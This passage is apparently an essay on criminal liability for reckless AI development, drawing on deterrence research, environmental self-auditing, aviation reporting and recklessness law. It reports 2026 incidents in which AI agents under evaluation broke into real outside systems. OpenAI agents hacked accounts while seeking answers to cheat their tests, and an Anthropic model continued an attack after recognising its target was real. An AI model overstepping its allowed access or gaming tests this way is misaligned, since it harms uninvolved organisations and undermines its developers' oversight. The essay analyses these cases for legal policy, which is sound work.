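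Threats against the manager personally had a stronger and more consistent effect than threats against the company. That supports charging individuals, but the survey can't isolate the effect of prosecution because its measure of legal risk included being sued as well as being arrested. Participants estimated that risk themselves, and those who thought the offence dangerous tended to think punishment likely too, so some may have been deterred by the danger rather than by the threat of punishment. Few people took part. Only three of the 48 manufacturers approached agreed to help, and one later withdrew. About 12 per cent of the people invited separately logged in to the survey.

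Each extra point on an eleven-point scale of expected career benefit, however, raised the odds of offending by 22 per cent, even after Simpson's team accounted for legal and informal risks. Hotlines, audits and ethics codes made no significant difference, but the survey had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The broadest review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), is the least encouraging about deterrence. It searched for research on every kind of corporate crime, and nearly half of the results it used concerned the environment. The table shows its average correlations for studies that compared people or companies at a single time. Zero means no deterrent effect and 1 means a perfect one.

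| Type of intervention | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.03 (11 results) | 0.08 (10 results) |
| Several types together | 0.10 (5 results) | 0.11 (6 results) |

Only the figures in the bottom row are statistically significant. The two figures for companies are close together and all four are small, so they do not show that punishment fails and mixtures succeed. The category of punitive sanctions also includes much more than prosecution.

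Members of the same team later combined 80 results from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) and again found a consistent effect only for mixtures of interventions. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, but not in every type of study. They think regular inspections combined with education or cooperation may have a substantial impact. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review but low confidence in the 2016 one.

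These averages are hard to reconcile with a two-thirds fall in violations at paper mills. The reviews mix crimes as different as price-fixing and pollution, and few of the underlying studies could separate cause from effect as carefully as Shimshack and Ward did. Simpson and colleagues found that weaker study designs tended to show more deterrence, whereas they should show less if their main flaw were that enforcement goes where the violations are. Regular enforcement with modest fines probably deters polluters. Prosecution probably adds something, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

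### A handful of very rich companies

Some of this should carry over to AI. There are so few frontier developers that if one were prosecuted, the heads of all the others would hear about it within hours. If paper mills changed their behaviour after a neighbouring mill paid $48,000, the trial of an AI executive could have a large effect on the rest of the industry.

However, the mills had to meet a limit every month, and a regulator could fine them for missing it. Even so, the effect of a fine seems to have weakened by the second year. A crime that applied only to catastrophic AI releases might go unused for a decade, and developers could reasonably start to doubt that anyone would enforce it. Duties to test models and report incidents would give officials something to enforce every year. Enforcing these smaller duties steadily might make the threat of prosecution for a larger offence more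 believable, though no study has tested this.

The chance of punishment is especially low if prosecutors must wait for harm. Suppose the early release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and a court would convict the company half the time after a disaster. The overall chance of conviction is then 1 in 2,000, and the fine needed to cancel out a $5 billion gain is $10 trillion. If releasing the model without the required tests were itself a crime, and half of such releases led to a conviction, the necessary fine would be $10 billion, which is within the American limit of twice the gain. Bringing the necessary fine within legal limits is the strongest argument from deterrence for punishing the dangerous act itself.

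Much of the $5 billion gain from an early release may come from reaching customers before a rival does. If the law makes every developer wait, an early release might be worth only $500 million to any of them, because customers have nowhere else to go in the meantime. At a 5 per cent chance of conviction, the fine needed to deter it then falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. But the reward for hurrying remains if any serious competitor is in a country that does not enforce a similar rule.

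A company that expects to fail if it comes second has even less reason to fear a fine, since it may go bankrupt either way. Prison could still deter its chief executive, but perhaps not if she believes a less careful rival will build the same system. She may then think breaking the law is the responsible choice. Simpson's survey measured a similar attitude, the belief that people should obey the law only when it agrees with their own sense of right. Respondents who held this belief were somewhat more willing to offend, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors, including career benefits. Staff who own shares in an AI developer may have much more to gain personally than a manager at a paper mill.

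Finally, some of the disasters that people fear from AI could leave no court able to punish anyone. The formula then gives an expected penalty of zero, whatever sentence the statute provides. An executive who would die in the disaster already has a stronger reason to be careful than any prison term could give her. If she goes ahead anyway, she presumably thinks the disaster is very unlikely, so the threat of punishment afterwards will hardly change her mind. She may worry more that an inspector will ask next month why she skipped the tests.

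## Will firms stop looking for danger?

If an executive can go to prison for what she knew about a dangerous AI model, her lawyers may advise her to learn less about it. This is probably the most serious objection to a crime of reckless AI development, because such a law could make AI more dangerous even if prosecutors never used it. The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody acts knowingly or recklessly without being aware of a danger or a risk.
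2. A developer largely decides what its staff find out about a model and what they write down.
3. A test that reveals a danger is therefore evidence against the company, produced at the company's own expense.
4. Developers will respond by testing less, keeping fewer records and publishing less.
5. The lost information would have prevented more harm than the threat of prosecution does.

The argument that criminal liability discourages firms from looking for danger is strongest when the crime requires knowledge. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model can help someone make a pathogen. A conclusive test would cost $20 million, and fixing a dangerous model would cost $500 million in delays, so the expected cost of testing is $70 million. If the only crime is releasing a model that the company knows to be dangerous, the company can avoid both that cost and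 criminal liability by skipping the test, because nobody would know that the model was dangerous.

A charge of recklessness is harder to escape, because the chief executive already knows there is a risk. A jury could decide that a 10 per cent chance is substantial and that saving the price of a test does not justify taking it. Skipping the test would then help convict her. But prosecutors would have to prove what she suspected about this model, which is difficult if nobody wrote the estimate down. A recklessness crime probably gives developers more reason to stop keeping records than to stop testing.

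Developers also have commercial reasons to test, because they have to know what a model can do in order to sell it. A test of how well a model finds software flaws is useful for both sales and safety. Tests of whether a model deceives its makers have less commercial value, so a lawyer worried about liability could cut them more easily. Companies can also limit what outsiders learn. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

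### The EPA's bargain with polluters

Polluters have faced a similar choice for decades. An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it is obeying pollution law. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) describe a common view that companies audit too little because they fear regulators will use the findings against them.

A 1995 survey by the accountants Price Waterhouse suggests that enforcement both encourages and discourages audits. More than 90 per cent of the companies that audited said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. But more than half of respondents said they would audit more if penalties were lower for violations they found and corrected.

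The EPA offered roughly that exchange in its Audit Policy of December 1995. The revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), has nine conditions.

| Condition | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an audit or a compliance system |
| Voluntary discovery | The law did not require the monitoring that revealed the violation |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days |
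| Independent disclosure | It was not merely anticipating a government or private case |
| Correction | It fixed the violation and any harm |
| Prevention | It took steps to avoid a recurrence |
| No repetition | It had no recent violation of the same kind |
| No serious danger | The violation caused no serious harm and posed no imminent and substantial endangerment |
| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the information it needed |

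A company that meets all nine conditions pays no punitive civil penalty, although the EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions pays a quarter of the punitive penalty.

The EPA promises less about prosecution. It generally won't recommend charges against a company that meets the last eight conditions, acts in good faith and adopts a system to prevent further violations. But the promise does not apply if corporate officials were consciously involved in the violation, hid it or were wilfully blind to it. It also does not protect individuals, and the Justice Department makes the final decision on whether to prosecute.

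Copying this EPA policy would do little to reassure an AI executive deciding whether to commission a test, because it might protect her company but would still leave her open to prosecution. The EPA also withholds protection from companies that consciously disregard their legal obligations, which is close to the conduct a recklessness crime would punish.

Many states have been more generous. An audit privilege lets a company keep its audit report out of court and away from the public, and an immunity law cancels penalties for violations that the company finds and discloses. In 2012 the State of Connecticut counted 26 states with privilege and immunity laws and 19 with policies modelled on the EPA's.

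The EPA has opposed these state laws, warning in *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* that some of them can impede the pursuit of environmental crimes. A privilege would be a particular problem in prosecuting recklessness, because the engineer's memo about the failing valve may be the only proof that the manager knew of the risk, and the company could try to classify the memo as part of an audit. Hester (2022) points out that nobody has comprehensive data on whether such privileges encourage good behaviour or hinder regulators.

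### What the polluters confessed

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared these disclosures with violations that regulators had found by ordinary means. The typical self-disclosed violation seems to have been relatively minor, and was more likely to concern reporting than emissions.

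*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, a larger study, compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 others that regulators had caught. Here too, companies tended to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting rules, not more serious breaches of emission limits or permits.

These results fit the theory that companies avoid looking for serious trouble, but the EPA's conditions would produce much the same pattern. A company does not qualify if it has caused serious harm, or if it discovers excess emissions through monitoring that the law requires, which is how many factories find them. The studies can't measure how many serious violations went undiscovered because companies avoided looking.

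Companies that came forward seem to have improved. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found better compliance and environmental performance among firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. But a 2008 version of their study found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records and none at those with worse histories. This is discouraging because regulators have the most to gain from reforming companies that have behaved badly.

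Firms can also disclose violations to avoid inspections. Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, found that hazardous waste facilities that reported themselves faced fewer inspections afterwards, and that those with poor records benefited most. A polluter might therefore report a minor violation, such as a late form, to keep inspectors from checking its waste drums. The regulator would lose more than it gained, especially if monitoring self-policing companies works better than warning them. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Short's research on plants covered by the Clean Air Act suggests it does.

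Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage disclosure. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, while the study of 551 companies found no such effect. But its comparison group was companies that regulators had caught, many presumably through inspections, which could have hidden the effect.

### Making ignorance expensive

Courts already have a partial answer to deliberate ignorance in the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat someone who avoids the truth on purpose as if he knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case before the US Supreme Court, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Drawing on criminal law, the Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes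 deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

An AI developer that cancelled a test because early results looked bad might meet this definition of wilful blindness. A developer that never planned the test probably would not, because it took no deliberate step and a 10 per cent chance of danger is not a high probability. The Court said that recklessness requires less than wilful blindness, so a crime of recklessness already covers some of the people who would escape a crime that requires knowledge by not looking for danger.

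Lawmakers could also require the test. In the earlier example, the company saved $70 million on average by skipping it. If an inspector has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a missing test, a fine of about $78 million cancels out the saving, and most frontier developers could pay that. The main weakness is that a company can satisfy the duty with an easy test, so someone outside the company has to set the test or check its quality. The law also cannot require a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. To solve this, Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine for a violation on how hard the company looked for it.

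Another approach is to make test records useful as a defence. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a failure-to-prevent offence for developers whose AI causes serious harm. A company with no records would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable, which would make destroying them risky. However, the offence may also encourage companies to write records mainly for a future jury.

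The penalty discount for disclosing a danger has to be large if outsiders are unlikely to discover it. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that regulators can save resources by offering people who report themselves a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Suppose a company sees a 2 per cent chance that a court will fine it $1 billion. Staying silent costs it $20 million on average, so if it cares only about money, it will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower. If outsiders have almost no chance of discovering the danger, the company will report it only in return for near-total immunity.

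Immunity works better if concealment is a separate crime. American federal law already allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. But it does not forbid a developer from routinely deleting all test transcripts after 30 days, so lawmakers would need to add a duty to keep them.

### How pilots report mistakes

Aviation regulators have probably done the most to protect people who honestly report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but no national system existed to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took it over the next year, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could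 suspend their licences.

A pilot who reports an incident to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still investigate if it has other evidence. European law also protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those who commit wilful misconduct or severely disregard an obvious risk.

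Aviation regulators still punish recklessness but make it safe to report ordinary errors. They also protect the individual who reports, whereas the EPA's policy mainly protects the company. A system for AI would need to protect both, since an engineer won't report a failed safety test if only her employer benefits. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model might identify the company.

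### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

In the summer of 2026, AI companies made several disclosures of this kind without formal protection. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into outside organisations' real systems.

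Anthropic had asked the models to hack into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. In one incident, a model took login details from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing.

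Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and published its account a week later, including much that a defence lawyer would have cut. Anthropic wrote that it could have found the problem sooner by checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran, which is close to admitting negligence. It also disclosed that one model had recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Anthropic attributed its approach to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers look for causes without blaming individuals. It could review past tests only because it had generally kept the records.

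The company did take some legal risk. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* raised the possibility of criminal liability under computer misuse laws, and reported that Anthropic did not immediately answer questions about its legal exposure. But a prosecution was unlikely. The main American hacking law requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current statute. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI's director suggested his agents would concentrate on people who create AI models in order to commit crimes.

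A recklessness crime would probably not have covered the three incidents either, since Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Anthropic's account would put the company at greater legal risk if something similar happened again. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such hacks developers can no longer claim they didn't know what their models could do. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found a fourth case by September. In a follow-up, Anthropic disclosed that newer models still behaved similarly "at concerning rates" in a simulation of one of the incidents.

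This gives a developer a strong reason to fix its tests, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to oppose the next review. Which reason is stronger may depend on what the company already suspects. In June, a company that suspected nothing would have been legally safer not looking. After OpenAI's announcement, every developer had a warning, and refusing to look could itself have been evidence of recklessness. A recklessness crime would therefore discourage the first search for a new danger more than the searches that follow a rival's disclosure. The first disclosure in this series was hardly spontaneous, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack.

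Meta was less forthcoming than Anthropic, although it faced the same weak threat of prosecution. According to Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Meta learned from Irregular that one of Meta's models had attacked an outside company. The Information broke the story using unnamed sources, and Meta confirmed it in a short statement on 5 August, promising a full account later. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask whether the company had told any federal agency and whether it had kept earlier incidents secret. Compulsory reporting would probably have got more information from Meta, while Anthropic might have needed only an assurance that prosecutors would not use its candour against it.

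OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that a company may still disclose incidents while under investigation. While California's attorney general was investigating it, OpenAI announced that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations. But a company that expects subpoenas has less to gain from silence than one that doesn't expect its secrets to be exposed.

Developers also describe dangers before anything goes wrong. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports what they tested and what risks they found. Prosecutors could use it to prove that a developer knew of a risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that accounts of the OpenAI attack would read like a "confession of guilt" if human employees had done the same things. But a system card also records safeguards, which can help show that a developer did not disregard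 the risk. Companies that report a serious danger and then do little about it have the most to fear, and their lawyers may well suggest vaguer wording.

### Moving the danger abroad

A developer that dislikes a criminal law could leave the country instead of hiding its test results. Economists studying whether strict pollution rules drive factories away have found some movement. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that broke federal air standards, and so faced tighter regulation, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987, the more tightly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Many of those jobs may have moved to the cleaner counties, so the national loss was probably much smaller.

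Some production did go abroad. Rema Hanna (2010) estimated that amendments to the Clean Air Act led regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Shinsuke Tanaka and colleagues (2022) found that the air near affected American plants improved after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009. But exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and the health of newborns worsened near Mexican recycling plants.

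These studies measured how firms responded to the cost of cleaner production, not to the fear of prison, so they are only a rough guide to AI. Developers can rent computers abroad more easily than a metals firm can move a smelter, though they may not be able to take their staff or get enough advanced chips. They would gain little from moving if the law covered anyone who offered a model to customers in the country. Some may instead withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an advanced AI model in the European Union because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there.

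Withdrawal would not necessarily make the country safer. Mexico suffered most of the harm from the relocated battery recycling, but a model whose weights a company publishes abroad can be used against people anywhere. A crime that applied only to public release might also persuade developers to keep their strongest models for internal use, out of public view.

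## When is building a dangerous AI system reckless?

The heads of several frontier developers have said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe, and they keep building it. Their critics call this reckless. The word has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use, and knowingly taking a risk isn't enough to meet it. Anyone who drives to work knowingly takes a small risk of killing somebody, but most drivers aren't reckless.

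### Four things to prove

The definition in the *Model Penal Code* has four parts:

1. The defendant was aware of a risk and consciously disregarded it.
2. The risk was substantial.
3. The risk was unjustifiable.
4. Disregarding it was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the defendant's situation.

Jurors decide the last point by considering the nature and degree of the risk, what the defendant was trying to achieve, and the circumstances he knew about. The plant manager who read the engineer's memo and left the valve alone probably meets all four parts, because he put a river at risk only to avoid losing two days' production.

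A surgeon can take a very high risk without being reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's chief drafter, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will very likely kill a patient who has no safer option. The drafter admitted that no formula could settle such cases, so the jury has to weigh everything and decide whether the conduct "should be condemned".

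Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, concludes from the Code's official commentary that a defendant need only be aware that the risk was substantial, not that it was unjustifiable. On this reading, an AI executive could not escape conviction just by sincerely believing that her model was worth the danger. But Joshua Dressler, whom Simons quotes, would require proof that the defendant realised the risk was very likely unjustifiable.

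### The English and German versions

English law used to convict people who had never noticed an obvious risk. That changed in *R v G* (2003), when the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, they expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread to the shop and caused £1 million of damage. Under the new test, set out in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage*, a defendant is reckless only if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances he knew about.

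The English test does not explicitly require a substantial risk or a gross deviation. An executive who knowingly took a very small risk of disaster without a good reason might therefore be reckless in England, while American lawyers would first argue about whether the risk was substantial.

German law has no category of recklessness. Someone who foresees a harm and accepts it acts with a form of intent, while someone who foresees it but trusts that it won't happen is negligent. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, explain the difference through a 2016 street race in Berlin. Two men drove through red lights at up to 170 km/h, and one of them hit and killed another driver. A Berlin court convicted both of murder because it found they had accepted that someone might die. After several appeals, Germany's highest criminal court upheld one conviction and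 ordered a new trial for the other man.

| | What the defendant must have realised | What else prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | There was a substantial risk | The risk was unjustifiable, and disregarding it was a gross deviation |
| England | There was a risk | Taking it was unreasonable |
| Germany, for intent | The harm was possible | The defendant accepted the harm instead of trusting that it would not happen |

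The racers' defenders argued that a driver who accepted a fatal crash would also have accepted his own death, which is hard to believe of someone trying to win a race. An AI executive could make the same argument about a disaster that would kill her too. Critics of the verdict also pointed out that if racing shows an intent to kill, every race that ends safely is attempted murder. By the same logic, every risky AI release that hurt nobody would be an attempted mass killing. Davaanyam and colleagues report that several German scholars want a category like recklessness, partly because courts can rarely tell whether someone accepted a risk or hoped for the best.

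### "They know the danger"

Critics of the industry argue that AI developers meet each part of the American definition of recklessness: their leaders know AI could kill a great many people, the risk is substantial, nothing justifies imposing it on the public, and no law-abiding company would take it. If the critics are right, prosecutors may not need a new law, because many states already make it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, an offense called reckless endangerment.

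There is plenty of evidence that AI developers are aware of the risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that he thought the chance of catastrophe was 70 per cent. Calling for a ban on superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders says in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that if AI leaders acknowledge they are losing control of the technology, it is "irresponsible" to let them go further.

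These estimates cover AI in general, built by many companies over many years, but a prosecutor would have to prove what an executive knew about the risk from her own decision. Simons gives the example of a driver who runs a red light, knowing that this is dangerous but not that a pedestrian is nearby. If a general awareness of danger is enough for recklessness, then someone who crashes while distracted by a phone call is reckless too, and most negligence becomes recklessness. Still, a Texas court found a driver guilty of reckless manslaughter for speeding in the wrong lane at the crest of a hill, although she did not know that another car was coming.

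Developers' reports on particular models are better evidence. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, testified that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models may meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). A developer that released such a model could reply that it had added safeguards and believed the remaining risk was tiny.

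American courts have disagreed about defendants who see a danger but are confident they can control it. In one New York case that Simons describes, a man believed he could stop people's hearts and stab them without hurting them. He put three knives and a hatchet into a victim's chest, and the victim died. New York's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, because he might not have perceived the risk. A Texas court was less lenient toward a man who had killed someone in a quick-draw game with a loaded gun. Under the New York approach, an executive with an unreasonable faith in her safeguards might be negligent rather than reckless.

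An older objection to liability is that AI is unpredictable, and the law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm. For this reason, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a compensation fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, for victims who cannot win in court. The objection has weakened since 2020 because developers now test for specific dangers and publish what they find.

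### "The risk is substantial"

The Code does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial. On one reading that Simons considers, the threshold is fixed, perhaps at 5 per cent, whatever the harm. On the other, it depends on how bad the harm would be and how poor the excuse for risking it, so a 1 per cent chance of death might be substantial while a 1 per cent chance of a broken arm is not. The Colorado Supreme Court took the second view in *People v. Hall* (2000), after a skier at Vail had collided with another man and killed him. It held that even a small chance of harm can be substantial if the potential harm is great.

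On the Colorado view, a small chance of catastrophe could be enough, which makes recklessness easier to prove than the federal pollution crime of knowing endangerment. But someone still has to estimate the chance, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the danger is negligible.

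This disagreement helps the defence less than it might seem. If nine engineers tell a bus driver that a bridge is perfectly safe and a tenth says it has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, a driver with no reason to prefer any of them should assume a chance of about 1 per cent, which is too high with a busload of passengers. An executive who has put the chance of disaster at 25 per cent also can't rely on LeCun's opinion, because the Code concerns the risk she was aware of.

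LeCun's opinion would be more useful to an executive who shared it. If a jury believed that she did, it would have to acquit her of recklessness, however badly she had misjudged the evidence. The law would then treat a worried executive more harshly than a complacent one who made the same decision, and companies might prefer to promote complacent executives.

### "Nothing justifies it"

The chief executive in the earlier example is about to publish a model's weights, which creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, or 1,000 deaths on average. Suppose that scientists will also use the model to find treatments that save 3,000 lives. Her engineers could spend six months removing most of the model's information about pathogens, which would reduce the chance of an epidemic to 1 in 10,000. Because of the delay, the treatments would save 300 fewer lives.

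| What jurors compare with releasing the model now | Average lives saved by releasing now | Average lives lost by releasing now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never releasing it | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 saved |
| Releasing the safer version in six months | 300 | 900 | 600 lost |
| Never releasing it, when a rival's safe model would lead to the same treatments | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 lost |

The release looks justified in the first row and reckless in the second, although the model and the danger are the same. The second comparison seems fairer, because the surgeon's operation is justified only if the patient has no safer option. Defence lawyers will prefer the first and cite potential benefits such as cures for cancer. Prosecutors should ask what the public would have lost if the company had waited.

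Whether building the system is reckless may also depend on who bears the risk. Suppose the million people in danger are patients who have agreed to a treatment. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying from it and a 0.3 per cent chance of being saved by it, so for many of them agreeing is sensible. Now suppose the people saved are the company's customers, while the million in danger live elsewhere and have not been asked. The expected numbers of people killed and saved are the same, but most people would not let a doctor kill one stranger to save three patients. The law sometimes allows people to endanger strangers, as when an ambulance drives through a red light, but usually under public rules rather than on the driver's own estimate of the benefits.

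The same reasoning applies to the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people is accepting 80 million deaths on average, more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year. An executive who expected AI to prevent most deaths from disease might argue that the risk was worth taking. But her calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born, and she would be deciding for everyone alive without their agreement.

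### "No law-abiding company would do it"

Executives often argue that if they stopped, a less careful company would build the same system. Jurors could take this into account, because the Code requires them to consider the circumstances the defendant knew about. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in three months anyway, our chief executive's decision adds only about three months of danger. But the decision also brings the treatments forward by only three months, so its benefits are smaller too.

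A more basic problem with the excuse that rivals would build the system anyway is that every developer can use it, which would leave nobody responsible for a danger they created together. It is no defense to burglary that another burglar was on his way to the same house. The excuse is more convincing from a company that can show it takes precautions its rivals don't and has supported laws that would bind them all. It is least convincing from one that skipped its own tests to stay ahead, much as each of the racers in Berlin drove faster because of the other.

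A developer could also argue that it did what the rest of the industry does, so its conduct was not a gross deviation from normal practice. In civil cases this is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held two tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugboats carried them. The argument would be stronger in a criminal trial, since a jury may hesitate to imprison someone for doing what all her competitors do. Prosecutors could best answer it by pointing to a written standard, such as the safety framework the defendant's own company published.

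### When a user does the harm

For a crime such as manslaughter, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant caused the death, which is difficult if a terrorist or murderer made the final decision to kill. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of Simon Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death because the man had made a free and informed choice. Lawyers for an AI developer could argue that a terrorist who uses its model chooses just as freely.

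Some American juries have convicted people whose earlier conduct contributed to a killing by someone else. In 2024 Jennifer and James Crumbley became the first American parents convicted of manslaughter over a mass shooting by their child. They had bought their teenage son a handgun, and left him at school on the morning of the attack after staff showed them his violent drawings. An AI developer rarely knows that much about a user, though it might if its monitoring had flagged that user. An endangerment offence would largely avoid this difficulty, because prosecutors could convict a developer for creating a risk without having to prove it was responsible for what a particular user did.

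### Ecocide as a model

In June 2021, a panel of twelve lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed that the International Criminal Court be able to try people for ecocide. The panel defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows there is a substantial likelihood that they will cause severe environmental damage that is also widespread or long-term. An act is "wanton" if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

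The word "wanton" covers acts that no other law forbids, and the damage does not have to happen for an act to be a crime. Both features would suit a law on AI. A drafter could replace the reference to environmental damage with one to mass death and keep most of the other words.

The adapted definition would still let many reckless developers go free. Our chief executive would be acquitted because a 1 in 1,000 chance is not a substantial likelihood. Even if it were, 1,000 deaths are not clearly excessive beside 3,000 lives saved, and the definition leaves unclear whether to compare the release with a safer one. It also counts economic benefits, which could be enormous for a leading AI company. Some international lawyers similarly objected that the original definition allows a polluter to justify destruction by its profits. An AI version would work better if it counted only benefits that the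 developer could not have achieved more safely.

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the International Criminal Court's founding treaty in September 2024. The member states do not appear to have adopted the proposal by December 2026. If they cannot agree unanimously, two-thirds of them must support it. The change would probably bind only the states that ratified it. The United States and China are not members, and the court tries individuals, not companies. Belgium's parliament approved a new criminal code in 2024 that includes a narrow version of the crime.

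### The July 2026 incident

The test can be applied to a real case, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents with reduced safeguards, and the agents were looking for answers that would help them cheat. Fortune (2026) reported that they had got into four accounts on four publicly available services. Slabe cites an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that around 700 agents took part.

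Suppose it had been a crime to recklessly allow an AI system being tested to break into other people's computers. OpenAI's staff knew the agents might be good at hacking, because they were measuring that ability. But they had put the agents in a closed environment, presumably because they expected it to contain them. Without evidence that someone doubted it would, prosecutors could at most have argued that the staff were negligent.

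According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the breach. Responders traced the activity to the agents, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

This alert is the closest known equivalent of the engineer's memo, but its value as evidence depends on how the staff understood it. If they thought the agents might reach outside systems and continued because the test was important, their conduct was close to the plant manager's. If they thought the behaviour was odd but harmless and confined to OpenAI's own network, they made a mistake, perhaps a bad one. A prosecutor would want their messages from that day to help establish what they believed. Under the American rule on corporate guilt, recklessness by one of these employees could make OpenAI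 guilty even if no executive had heard of the alert.

OpenAI would have a good argument that the risk served a worthwhile purpose, because finding out whether a model is dangerous is useful to everybody. It would have a weaker argument that the risk was necessary. Pausing an evaluation to investigate probably delays it by a few days, and the risk of continuing fell on outsiders who knew nothing about it. But the likely harm was stolen data rather than death, so jurors might require a higher probability before they called the risk substantial. They would also hear that Anthropic had failed to notice three intrusions by its own models, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI fell far below the industry's standard.

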